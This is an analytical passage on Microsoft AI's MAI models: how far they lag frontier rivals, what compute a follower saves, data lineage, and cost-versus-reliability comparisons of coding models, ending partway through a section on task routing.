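At Ignite, Microsoft AI compared its coding and security models with five rivals. Of these, only Claude Opus 5.5 has a fairly precise release date. *Alors qu’Anthropic présente Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI retarde son nouveau modèle* (Furno, 2026) reports that it came out a few days before Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic presented on 28 September. The other four are missing from Epoch's data of 1 September, so they probably came out between late August and Microsoft's announcement on 17 November. GPT-6 Astra was probably out by late September, when OpenAI was already delaying GPT-6.1.

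| Rival | MAI model | Release in 2026 | Place in its maker's range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | MAI-Code-2 | Late August to mid-November | Probably just below Astra |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | MAI-Code-2 | Late September | Below Fable, above Sonnet |
| GPT-6 Luna | MAI-Code-2-Flash | Late August to mid-November | Probably the smallest |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | MAI-Code-2-Flash | Late August to mid-November | The smallest, below Sonnet |
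| GPT-6 Astra | MAI-Cyber-2-Flash | Probably by late September | At the top until GPT-6.2 Astra |

The places of Sol and Luna are inferences from the previous generation, GPT-5.6, in which Sol scored 161, Terra 159 and Luna 156.

Microsoft says MAI-Code-2 comes close to Opus 5.5 on demanding coding work but does not equal it. Opus 5.5 was seven to eight weeks old at the time, so the lag behind Anthropic's Opus line was at least that long. It seems likely that MAI-Code-2 was at least as good as the previous version, Opus 5, which came out on 24 July, though Microsoft's comparison doesn't establish this. If so, the lag was less than four months.

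A lag of two to four months would still be too short an estimate for coding as a whole, because Opus 5.5 was not the leading model. Anthropic designed it to compete with the much larger Fable 5.1, which was already on the market. Lee reports that Fable 5.1 had the best software engineering score, 167.

MAI-Code-2-Flash is further behind the frontier than Microsoft's comparison suggests. Microsoft says it matches GPT-6 Luna, but small models are already behind the frontier when they are released. GPT-5.6 Luna matched the best model from five months earlier, and Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the best from six and a half months earlier. If the newer small models are similar, and were up to three months old by Ignite, then MAI-Code-2-Flash was about five to nine months behind the frontier. This estimate is very rough because it uses general scores to judge a coding model.

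Microsoft's claimed win over GPT-6 Astra on security implies a very short lag or none, since Astra had led the whole ECI earlier in the autumn. Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Astra eight days before Microsoft's announcement. If Fable 5.2 was the first model to do better on the security benchmark, CyberGymE2E, Microsoft was eight days behind.

These estimates range from a lead to a lag of nine months. Averaging them would not measure general ability, because they are for three different models, and Microsoft built each one for a particular kind of work and chose the rivals to compare it with. MAI-Cyber-2-Flash, for example, may be much worse than Astra at everything except security, and the benchmark would not show it.

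Even a general model can be months ahead in one subject and behind in another. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, a difference of five months' progress at the usual pace. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall on Kan and colleagues' test but did badly at software engineering. To put one number on Microsoft's lag, an outside tester would have to run a single general MAI model through the same broad set of tests as its rivals. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that even the leaders' capabilities are getting harder to measure.

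## Why it can cost less to follow

Nadella's condition for accepting the lag was that Microsoft could create its models with 5 to 20 percent of the leaders' computing power. As a rule of thumb, the number of calculations needed to train a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A follower can save money by making the model smaller, training it on less text, or using methods that get more capability out of each calculation.

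### Where the savings come from

Developers keep finding better model designs and training techniques, and a company that starts later can use them from the first day. One example, the mixture-of-experts design, splits most of a model into many "experts" and uses only a few of them on each token. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical paper on its June reasoning model, gives the size as 1 trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active. If every parameter were active, the same training run would take almost 29 times as many calculations. The real saving is smaller, because a model that used all its parameters would also be more capable.

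A follower also knows which approaches worked. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length. When Microsoft built its own first reasoning model, released 21 months later, it still had to work out how to do this well, but it already knew the idea worked. This kind of knowledge reduces the number of failed experiments, but not the size of the final training run.

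Newer chips make training cheaper and faster, but they don't reduce the number of calculations. Microsoft trained MAI-1-preview, a model from August 2025, on about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and a cluster of the newer GB200s, according to Dataconomy (2025). For MAI-Thinking-1, it used at most 8,192 GB200s at a time. The leaders can buy new chips too, so newer chips give a follower an advantage only over models the leaders trained on older chips. If Nadella was counting calculations, newer chips don't affect his percentages.

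A narrower model can be smaller, as MAI-Code-1-Flash is, so each token costs less in both training and use. But a small model can still be expensive to train, because by the formula above, training on more tokens takes more compute. At Ignite, Suleyman described the aim as packing more tokens, knowledge and expertise into the same number of parameters, according to 商傳媒's *微軟 Ignite 發表自研 AI 模型 力推企業基礎建設叫陣同業* (2026). Microsoft recovers the extra training cost when customers run the model.

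### How much waiting saves

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed. Their work is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, though their paper uses a different scale. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. Then they calculated how fast b had risen among the leading models. Their central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a sixth every year.

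A follower that waits t years would then need 1/6^t of the compute that the leader used to reach the same capability. It would need 64 percent as much after three months and 41 percent after six. The share would fall to 20 percent after about 11 months and to 5 percent after about 20.

By this calculation, waiting alone can't produce Nadella's figures. With a six-month lag, Microsoft would still have to halve the remaining compute by other means to reach 20 percent, or cut it eightfold to reach 5 percent. With a three-month lag, it would have to cut the remaining compute about threefold to reach 20 percent, or thirteenfold to reach 5 percent.

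But this compares Microsoft's model with an older one of equal capability. Monitor's paraphrase has Nadella comparing MAI with the most capable models, which presumably means the current ones, and MAI doesn't have to be as good as those. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, and their average k was 0.168. A follower using today's methods to reach the capability of t years ago would need

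exp(−0.55 × t / 0.168)

of the compute in the leader's current model. That is much more favourable to Microsoft.

| Lag | Share of the compute in the leader's older, equally capable model | Share of the compute in the leader's current model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 64% | 44% |
| 6 months | 41% | 19% |
| 11 months | 19% | 5% |
| 20 months | 5% | Less than 1% |

With a six-month lag, the second comparison just meets Nadella's condition without any other savings. With a two-month lag, which was Suleyman's estimate in December, the share of compute would be 58 percent. Microsoft would find it hard to stay only two months behind with a general model while using a fifth of the compute, unless it had found something the leaders had missed.

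All these numbers are rough. The annual improvement was about 4, 5 and 20 times for the three Llama families, and the full range was from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Even at 50 times a year, waiting three months would only reduce the compute needed in the first comparison to 38 percent.

Ho and colleagues also assumed that better methods help equally at every scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) notes that many improvements help large runs more than small ones, so a follower with a smaller run would gain less from the same methods. The effect on Microsoft is probably modest, because a run at 5 to 20 percent of the leader's compute is still very large.

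The most doubtful assumption is that the follower gets the leaders' new methods immediately. If the methods take three months to spread, a follower six months behind would need 64 percent of the older model's compute instead of 41 percent, and about 30 percent of the current model's instead of 19 percent.

### What Microsoft has disclosed

Microsoft has published enough about MAI-Thinking-1 for outsiders to estimate its training compute. *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, a set of Chinese notes on the technical paper, lists 30 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by two shorter phases of 3.4 trillion and 150 billion tokens to teach the model to handle much longer documents. The model has 35 billion active parameters, so at the usual estimate of six calculations per active parameter per token, training took about 7 × 10^24 calculations. This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and all the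 experiments.

Outsiders can compare that with what one of the leaders used. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in his December post that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 calculations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that an Anthropic co-founder confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov guesses that it probably covers Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8.

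If Nesov is right, Microsoft's run was more than 7 percent of the size of the one for Opus 4.6, which Microsoft says it matched in software engineering. Microsoft's run was within Nadella's 20 percent if Opus 4.6 took at least 3.5 × 10^25. So the June model may well have met the condition, at least for coding and without counting Microsoft's reinforcement learning.

According to the notes, 55 percent of the text in the two later phases was code and 35 percent was science, engineering and mathematics. Microsoft had far more web text and PDFs than it needed, and the model was trained on only about half of the unique tokens available from each. With that much to spare, a developer can select the better text, which should teach the model more per calculation. A blog post on the data, also titled *MAI-Thinking-1*, says Microsoft checked its decisions on "scaling ladders", series of small test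 models of increasing size. This costs less than discovering a bad decision in the full run.

### Distillation and "clean" lineage

Distillation can greatly reduce a follower's training costs. A model trained by reinforcement learning has to attempt a problem many times before it finds a good solution. If a stronger model has already found one, the follower can train on that solution and skip most of the attempts. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate, so any savings from distillation would be in addition to the sixfold rate.

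Microsoft says it gave up this saving when it trained MAI-Thinking-1 on clean data and, in Suleyman's words, "without distillation from third-party models". The technical reason, according to the blog post on the data, is that Microsoft's researchers believe capabilities learned by imitation are harder to steer and less robust, and so make a poor starting point for long reinforcement learning.

The term "third-party" excludes Microsoft's own models, and Microsoft did distil from those. It trained copies of the base model as specialists in different subjects, then trained a single student model on their outputs. It avoided AI-generated text in pretraining but used it in at least one later stage.

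"Clean" needs qualification too. According to 许, in *微软CEO纳德拉：AI时代护城河不在模型，而在公司独有的学习回路*, Nadella told a Stanford class that the data infringed no copyrights. But the technical paper describes a Microsoft crawl of about 1.2 trillion web pages, which filtering reduced to 794 billion. Microsoft can't have negotiated licences for all of those, though it may have a good legal argument for using them without permission.

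Microsoft built some of its other models on those of other companies. Guyot (2026) reports in *L'étrange paradoxe* that Microsoft built Decision-1, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of choices, on Qwen3.5-9B from the Chinese company Alibaba. For Decision-1.1 it switched to Google's Gemma 4 26B, according to 商傳媒. Microsoft also adapted an early MAI model from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, rather than making it from scratch, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*.

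These are open-weight models, meaning their developers have published the trained parameters. A company that starts from one pays nothing for pretraining, which makes this the cheapest way to follow. But Microsoft can't vouch for such a model's original training data or say whether its developer used distillation.

The Decision models don't disprove the claim about MAI-Thinking-1, since Microsoft never said that everything it sells has a clean lineage. But they suggest that Microsoft is selective about where it wants one. It was willing to adapt someone else's work for a small model that sorts requests, and it paid for pretraining where it wanted its own base model that it could keep improving for years.

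### The October claim

Suleyman made his boldest statement about efficiency on 15 October 2026, at the staff meeting that Ehsan described. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 had just finished pretraining. According to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which relays Business Insider's report, Suleyman told staff that the model was better than the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, code-named "Spud", and that Microsoft had used a quarter of the compute.

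He was comparing how well the two base models predict patterns in data, which sounds like pretraining loss. Microsoft ran the comparison privately, using technical information about OpenAI's models that isn't public. Microsoft declined to comment to Business Insider, and OpenAI didn't respond.

Ehsan notes that Microsoft published no benchmark results, price or release date for the model, which was still in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a usable product. OpenAI had already finished that stage with GPT-5.6 Sol, which GPT-6 Astra had probably overtaken by then.

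Suleyman's comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning, and a better base model doesn't guarantee a better product. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on capability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Suleyman also told staff that MAI-Base-2 needed a twelfth of the computation of a DeepSeek model. Microsoft's public announcement that day put the gain in pretraining efficiency at 4 to 12 times, so his figure was the top of the range.

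In November, after OpenAI published its loss figures, Suleyman said that Microsoft's base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, "in the same ballpark" as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*). This is a weaker claim than his earlier "better", though a different test could explain the change. OpenAI's newest models scored below 0.8, and lower is better, so Microsoft was still behind them on this test, unless the gap comes from differences in how the two companies split text into tokens.

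This is still impressive for a team that had released its first reasoning model in June. The claim about compute is harder to assess. Microsoft disclosed that it trained MAI-Base-2 on about 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days, and that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active. If each chip performed 10^15 useful calculations a second, which is a reasonable guess, the run took about 5 × 10^25 calculations, seven times as many as MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining. By Suleyman's ratio, OpenAI's run would then have taken about 2 × 10^26.

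A quarter is slightly outside Nadella's range of 5 to 20 percent. For MAI-Base-2 to be within that range, the leader's model must have used at least 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate of a quarter also depends on OpenAI being the right company to compare with. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so MAI-Base-2 probably used more than half as much compute as many of them, before any reinforcement learning. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

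### What a follower still has to pay for

These comparisons cover only the final training run. A lab must also run experiments to decide what goes into it, and at the frontier these can easily use more compute than the run itself. If a company spends three times as much on experiments as on the final run, cutting the cost of the final run by 90 percent reduces the total by less than a quarter. Microsoft's overall saving therefore depends heavily on how many experiments it can skip.

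Microsoft can skip less work if the leaders keep their findings secret, and they do with many of them. When Anthropic redacted METR's report on its research, it said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that this information would save a competitor time, which supports the basic idea behind following, but the redactions keep competitors from learning it from Anthropic.

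*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In this model, a follower with as many researchers as the leader but only 5 to 20 percent of the research compute would make discoveries at 26 to 48 percent of the leader's speed. The exponents are one modeller's assumptions, but if they are roughly right, a company that cut back this much on experiments would fall further behind every year unless it got the rest of its methods from others.

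Kaplan wrote in his post that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute behind Claude have usually been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish similarly said that better methods can produce a stronger model with the same compute or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). This is encouraging for Microsoft, since it means a company doesn't need the world's largest training run to build a leading model. But it is a little at odds with Microsoft's statement to developers in its Build keynote that "Intelligence is now a function of compute."

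But Kaplan's account makes secrecy a bigger problem for a follower. If the leaders improved mainly through better methods, a follower that knows only their older methods would need about as much compute as the leaders use now, and would still be behind. It could have saved a lot by using those older methods to build a smaller model if the leaders had improved mainly by using more compute. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding better methods takes experiments.

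Microsoft is better placed than most followers because its contract gives it access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 at the latest. Suleyman's comparison with "Spud" suggests that Microsoft uses what it knows about OpenAI's models. It has no known right to Anthropic's methods, though, and Anthropic had the highest-scoring model when Nadella spoke. Microsoft can therefore save money on experiments that OpenAI has already run, but it has to repeat Anthropic's or do without the results.

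## When a cheaper model is good enough

However much Microsoft saves on training, a customer who picks an MAI model for general work still gets a weaker model than the best on the market. That can be a sensible purchase. A cheaper model is good enough for a task when a better model's extra capability would add less value than it costs. The buyer should therefore take the cheaper model when

extra price of the better model > extra chance of success × cost of a failure

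The cost of a failure is everything the buyer loses when the model gets the task wrong, including the time spent finding and fixing the mistake and any damage it does. That might be a few cents for a clumsy email draft, but it could be many thousands of dollars for a faulty change to a payment system, so a model that is good enough for the first job may be poor value for the second.

### Nadella's "two frontiers"

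Nadella made a similar argument in his essay of 6 December, "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence". He describes one frontier as what AI can do and the other, the "cost-to-outcome frontier", as what people can achieve with it and at what cost. Estrada (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's AI question for every business*, quotes him as writing that companies should ask "how much intelligence the task is worth", and that the models are "already plenty capable" for much everyday office work.

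He advises companies to start from the outcome they want, write tests that measure it, and pay for more intelligence only where results vary and a lot is at stake. They should then keep checking whether another model would give them a better result, or the same result for less. Estrada points out that a customer that can switch models also has more bargaining power with its suppliers, and that Microsoft sells the tools for switching.

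Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* had argued in July that most tasks don't need a general frontier model, because a company can tune a smaller model for one product and match the frontier there. Nadella's claim about office work seems broader, since it also covers untuned models. It won't hold for all office work. For example, none of the six models that Hong tested was good enough for Epoch AI's own work.

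Nadella borrows his economics from George Stigler, who asked in 1961 how long a shopper should keep looking for a lower price. *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Stigler's answer, which was that the returns fall with each extra search. Suppose shops charge anything from $100 to $200 for the same camera, with every price equally likely. On average, the lowest price a shopper finds is $150 after one shop, $133 after two, $125 after three and $120 after four. The second visit saves about $17, the third $8 and the fourth $5. If a visit costs $6 in time and fares, the shopper should stop after three, even though some other shop probably has a cheaper camera.

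Nadella treats intelligence like Stigler's visits to shops, where each extra one helps but eventually isn't worth its price. The comparison works well for tasks where a better model gives a slightly better answer, but less well where a small improvement determines whether the model can do the task at all. If a model can't find a particular bug, for example, a slightly better one that can is worth the full value of finding it. Stigler's shopper also learns each price as soon as they visit a shop, whereas someone who buys an answer from an AI model often has to pay for a check to learn whether it is right.

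### The coding scores and what they cost

Microsoft's most detailed evidence that its models are good enough in this sense is a set of claims it made at Ignite. Microsoft AI said that MAI-Code-2 reached 98 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality at about 40 percent of the price, and 96 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's performance at 5 percent of the price. Both price comparisons use the average cost per task, not the price per token.

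Microsoft ran these tests itself. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026), a cloud engineer's analysis from two days after the launch, reports that Microsoft ran the models in GitHub Copilot's command-line tool at the maximum reasoning setting. TrustList's *MAI Code 2*, an entry in a software directory, adds that Microsoft didn't allow subagents, helper agents that take on parts of a task. The headline figures are averages over four benchmarks, and each score is the percentage of tasks the model passed.

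| Benchmark | MAI-Code-2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2 | 69.0 | +4.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6 | 78.7 | +5.9 |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | 52.0 | 56.0 | −4.0 |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1 | 57.5 | −14.4 |
| Average | 63.2 | 65.3 | −2.1 |

MAI-Code-2 won on two benchmarks and lost on two, one of them badly, so "96 percent" doesn't mean it is slightly worse at everything. Aleinikov describes SWE-Atlas as a test of complex work across a whole repository (all of a project's code). Losing there is awkward for Microsoft, because GitHub (2026) recommends MAI-Code-2 for "repository-wide reasoning" and Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) lists the same skill among the model's strengths. According to TrustList, Microsoft concedes that it hasn't yet tuned the model for very long agent tasks or fundamental science.

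Testing in Copilot, Microsoft's own product, may also have helped Microsoft, because the two rival models might have done better in software their makers designed for them. For a company that already uses Copilot, though, this is the right test.

Aleinikov gives MAI-Code-2's token prices, GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists those of the two rivals, and the Chinese technology site DoNews reports Microsoft's figure for each model's average cost per task.

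| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Average cost per task | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAI-Code-2, promotional price | $0.50 | $2.50 | $0.31 | 63.2 |
| MAI-Code-2, list price | $1.00 | $5.00 | about $0.62 | 63.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.76 | 64.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $6.31 | 65.3 |

Microsoft calculated its percentages at a promotional price, which doubles after 17 May 2027. If nothing else changes, MAI-Code-2 will then still cost only about 10 percent as much per task as Opus 5.5, but about 81 percent as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. A buyer choosing a model for several years should use the list price.

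The comparison with Opus 5.5 probably exaggerates the saving for another reason. Opus costs exactly twice as much as Sol for every type of token at the standard rates, but it cost more than eight times as much per task, so it must have used about four times as many tokens. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports the company's claim that typical workloads cost about 40 percent less than with Opus 5, partly because the new model needs fewer tokens. The maximum reasoning setting may explain much of the cost, since it lets a model work on a problem for longer than many customers would pay for. At a lower setting, Opus would probably cost much less than $6.31 a task and might lose little of its score.

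Sol is a more informative comparison for MAI-Code-2 than Opus. By Microsoft's figures, Sol scored within 1.2 points of Opus at an eighth of the cost, so most buyers who cared about price would already have passed over Opus. MAI-Code-2 is modestly cheaper than Sol, but that saving will mostly disappear in May.

Microsoft's smaller coding model also complicates the case for MAI-Code-2. DoNews reports that MAI-Code-2-Flash averaged 61.0 percent on three of the four benchmarks, excluding FrontierCode, at 5.2 cents a task. MAI-Code-2 averaged 67.0 percent on the same three. The smaller model therefore got 91 percent of MAI-Code-2's score for about a sixth of the price, which makes it worth considering for anyone persuaded by "96 percent for 5 percent."

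Models with the same token prices can cost different amounts to use. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 have the same standard token prices, but Microsoft AI put the cost of doing the same tasks with MAI-Code-2-Flash at 65 percent of Luna's and 20 percent of Haiku's. By those figures, Haiku cost more than three times as much as Luna. Part of the reason may be that Haiku's token prices rise fivefold once a request exceeds 100,000 input tokens, while Luna's don't go up until 272,000.

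### The security claim

Microsoft AI says MAI-Cyber-2-Flash beat GPT-6 Astra at less than 2 percent of the cost per task on CyberGymE2E, which tests whether a model can find real software vulnerabilities. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash*, which takes its details from Microsoft's footnotes, gives the scores as 92.3 percent for Microsoft's model and 91.5 percent for Astra. Microsoft rightly left out 92 of the 905 tasks because they overlapped with its training data. On the remaining 813, the difference is six or seven tasks, which could easily be chance. It would be safer to claim that Microsoft's model is as good as Astra on this benchmark than that it is better.

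Microsoft also seems to have given Astra only half the reasoning budget. That may be why Astra didn't take the lead, but it should also have made Astra cheaper to run, so the cost comparison isn't unfair to it.

The 2 percent figure is harder to interpret because customers can't buy MAI-Cyber-2-Flash at its list price. Microsoft lists the model at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, exactly 1 percent of Astra's prices. That is plausible for a small model, since GPT-6 Luna sells for the same amount. But Microsoft offers the model only inside its own security products, starting in mid-December, and says its figures describe the cost of offline evaluation, not what a customer pays. Whether customers save money depends on what Microsoft charges for those products.

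### What others have found

Little independent evidence was available in the days after the launch. Aleinikov noted that Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, hadn't yet listed MAI-Code-2, and that engineers on the forum Hacker News were cautious for that reason. TrustList found no independent test either. Developers could at least try the model themselves, because GitHub added it to the paid Copilot plans on launch day and also made the Flash version available on the free plan.

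*MAI Code 2 and Flash*, Microsoft AI's product page, includes reports from two customers. A mobile network operator says its custom version of MAI-Code-2-Flash is better than GPT-6.1 Sol at standard 5G network analysis and 50 times cheaper. A developer of automated-driving software fine-tuned the same model on the company's past fixes for violations of MISRA, a coding standard for cars. It reports that in 44 percent of the cases where fixes from the frontier models it used had needed human rework, the tuned model's fix was ready to use and cost less than a tenth as much.

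The second result is impressive, but it covers only the cases that the frontier models got wrong. The 44 percent would be the same even if the tuned model failed on many of the cases that they got right. Microsoft also chose which customers to feature. Both used customised models for narrow work, so their experience supports Microsoft AI's argument from July better than it supports Nadella's broader claim about ordinary office work.

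The product page and TrustList also report a blind comparison in which 258 annotators preferred user interfaces built by MAI-Code-2 to those built by GPT-6.1 Sol 64 percent of the time. The cheaper model may be the better one for work like this, where a person can judge the result at a glance.

### How much a failure has to cost

A hypothetical example shows how the sums work. A frontier model succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and costs $1 a task. A cheaper model has 96 percent of that success rate, which is 76.8 percent, and costs 5 cents a task. If every failure costs the buyer F dollars, the average total cost of a task is

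frontier model: 1 + 0.20F

cheaper model: 0.05 + 0.232F

The cheaper model saves 95 cents per task but fails on 3.2 more tasks in every hundred. It costs less overall if each failure costs less than about $30 ($0.95 / 0.032) to clean up, which is half an hour of work for an engineer who costs $60 an hour.

A low price also makes some tasks worth doing for the first time, as Nadella argues in the essay. If a failure costs only the price of the attempt, the frontier model in this example pays for itself only on tasks worth more than $1.25 each, while the cheaper model does so on tasks worth more than 7 cents. A company might have thousands of small jobs between those two values, such as labelling old support tickets, that are worth doing only with the cheaper model.

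The same calculation works with Microsoft's own figures.

| Choice | Extra cost per task | Extra successes per 100 tasks | Failure cost at which the dearer model wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5 over MAI-Code-2, all four benchmarks | $6.00 | 2.1 | about $286 |
| Opus 5.5 over MAI-Code-2, SWE-Atlas only | about $6.00 | 14.4 | about $42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol over MAI-Code-2, promotional price | $0.45 | 0.9 | about $50 |
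| GPT-6.1 Sol over MAI-Code-2, list price | $0.14 | 0.9 | about $16 |

On average tasks, a failure would have to take up nearly five hours of that engineer's time before Opus was worth its price. On tasks like those in SWE-Atlas, about 40 minutes would be enough. The second row is based on SWE-Atlas tasks costing the same as the average. If they cost more, as harder tasks often do, the threshold is probably higher. The rows for Sol are rough because they rest on a difference of less than one point, but they suggest that at the list price, Sol would be worth paying for even if a failure took up only 16 minutes.

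The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5*, reached a similar view about another pair of models. It reported that early independent tests put Opus 5.5 ahead on quality and speed, while GPT-6 Sol cost much less per attempt. It recommended Sol for routine changes and high-volume work, and Opus for ambiguous debugging, difficult changes across a repository, and unsupervised jobs where a bad run wastes a lot of someone's time. This advice roughly matches what the break-even sums imply, though its reasoning was different.

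The main weakness of all these calculations is F, the average cost of a failure, which few companies know. A few expensive failures can raise it far above the cost of a typical one. If 99 out of 100 failures cost $1 each and the other takes down a website and costs $10,000, the average is about $101, far above the $30 in the hypothetical example. A buyer who looked only at typical failures would choose the wrong model.

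### Long tasks

Small differences in reliability matter much more when a task has many steps and each depends on the one before. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it has about a 61 percent chance (0.99^50) of getting through 50 steps without a mistake. At 98 percent per step, the chance falls to about 36 percent, so the less reliable model completes about 40 percent fewer tasks without a mistake.

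This greatly changes the break-even point. If the whole 50-step task cost $1 with the better model and 5 cents with the cheaper one, the better model would be worth its price once a failure cost more than about $4.

This arithmetic doesn't apply directly to Microsoft's "96 percent", because a coding benchmark task already takes an agent many steps, so the scores include some of the compounding. But Microsoft's customers may want to run agents for much longer than the benchmarks do. Microsoft AI talked at Ignite about agents that work around the clock, but it has also admitted that it hasn't tuned MAI-Code-2 for very long tasks.

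A single-try score can also make a model look more dependable than it is. If a model gets a recurring job right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it has only about an 86 percent chance of getting the job right five times in a row. Expensive models have the same problem, and a buyer who tries a model just once on each kind of task will probably miss it.

### Checks and retries

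Supporters of cheaper models reasonably reply that a buyer can afford to check the work and try again. Suppose an automatic test catches every failure, and each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. In the hypothetical example, up to two attempts with the cheaper model succeed 94.6 percent of the time, at an average cost of about 6 cents. One attempt with the frontier model succeeds 80 percent of the time and costs $1. Allowing a retry with the frontier model raises its success rate to 96 percent, at an average cost of $1.20, but allowing a third attempt with the cheaper model raises its rate to 98.8 percent for less than 7 cents on average.

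Checking helps even more on long tasks, because it can catch an early mistake before it affects later steps. If a check after each step catches 90 percent of errors and the model gets one more try, a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes all 50 steps about 89 percent of the time, up from 36. A model that is right 99 percent of the time per step reaches 95 percent with the same checks. The difference between the two models shrinks from 24 points to about 6.

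Retries only help if failure is partly bad luck. Some tasks are beyond a model, and it will fail at them every time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an example. AISI built a simulated company network with stronger defences than in its earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra broke in on every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores only about five points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, failed on every attempt.

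Five points is less than six months of progress at the usual pace, so on a task like this one, a lag the size of Microsoft's could be the difference between a model that always works and one that never does. Breaking into a defended network is far from ordinary office work, and AISI disabled the models' safeguards for the test. But security teams worry about this kind of attack, and AISI has not published a result on this network for MAI-Cyber-2-Flash. CyberGymE2E measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities in code, which is only one part of a long attack.

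Checking the model's work also has to be cheap. Software is a favourable case because programmers often have automatic tests that cost almost nothing to run. Without them, a person or an AI has to review the work. GitHub estimates that an AI review of a code change in Copilot costs about 25 cents on average at the lightest setting, $1.50 at the middle one and $10 at the most thorough. Ten minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour would also cost $10.

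Based on Microsoft's figures, each successful task costs 49 cents with MAI-Code-2, $1.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $9.66 with Opus 5.5 if nobody checks the work. If the buyer spends $10 on reviewing every attempt, those costs rise to $16.31, $16.79 and $24.97. MAI-Code-2 then costs 65 percent as much as Opus, up from 5 percent without review. It costs only 3 percent less than Sol, and at its list price it would save nothing.

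## Sending each task to a suitable model

Routing means automatically choosing which model handles each request. With it, a company can use a cheap model for most tasks and pay for a strong one only when the cheap one would fail, provided the router can identify those tasks. Routing lets Microsoft offer customers the best models even while its own trail behind, because Copilot can call OpenAI's or Anthropic's models when a task needs them. This works only as long as Microsoft has access to those models.

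### How a router works

GitHub's coding router is a good example because the company has described it in some detail. *Project HydraFusion* introduced it in 2026 as a research preview, and GitHub released the finished product, Copilot Fusion, on 28 October.

The router first estimates what a request needs. HydraFusion scores models on reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use, and picks the simplest workflow that it predicts will be good enough. If one model can probably do the job, that model does it alone.

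Otherwise the router may use a cascade, in which an efficient model makes the first attempt and a second model judges the result. If the judge rejects it, the task goes to a stronger model. According to GitHub's launch notes for Copilot Fusion, the stronger model starts over, so the money spent on the first attempt is lost.

In a third workflow, called critique, a model from a different family reviews the draft and the original model revises it once. The reviewer can't change any files.

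A small classifier can sometimes do the first step. In his December essay, Nadella gives the example of "decision engines", which choose from a fixed set of options in milliseconds. Constantin says Microsoft and its customers rely on them to decide whether a request needs a large model. Microsoft's Decision models do this kind of work.

The essay also cites a system for trade claims at Unilever, the consumer goods company. Trade claims are retailers' requests for money a manufacturer owes them, such as payment for running a promotion. This work seems to suit a router, since many claims are presumably routine and a company can check them against its agreements.

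### What routing saves

The average cost of a task in a cascade is

cheap attempt + check + share of tasks escalated × strong attempt

Suppose the cheap model costs $0.05 a task, the strong one costs $1, and a quarter of tasks escalate from the first to the second. Before the cost of checking, the average task costs $0.05 + 0.25 × $1 = $0.30, which is 70 percent less than always using the strong model.

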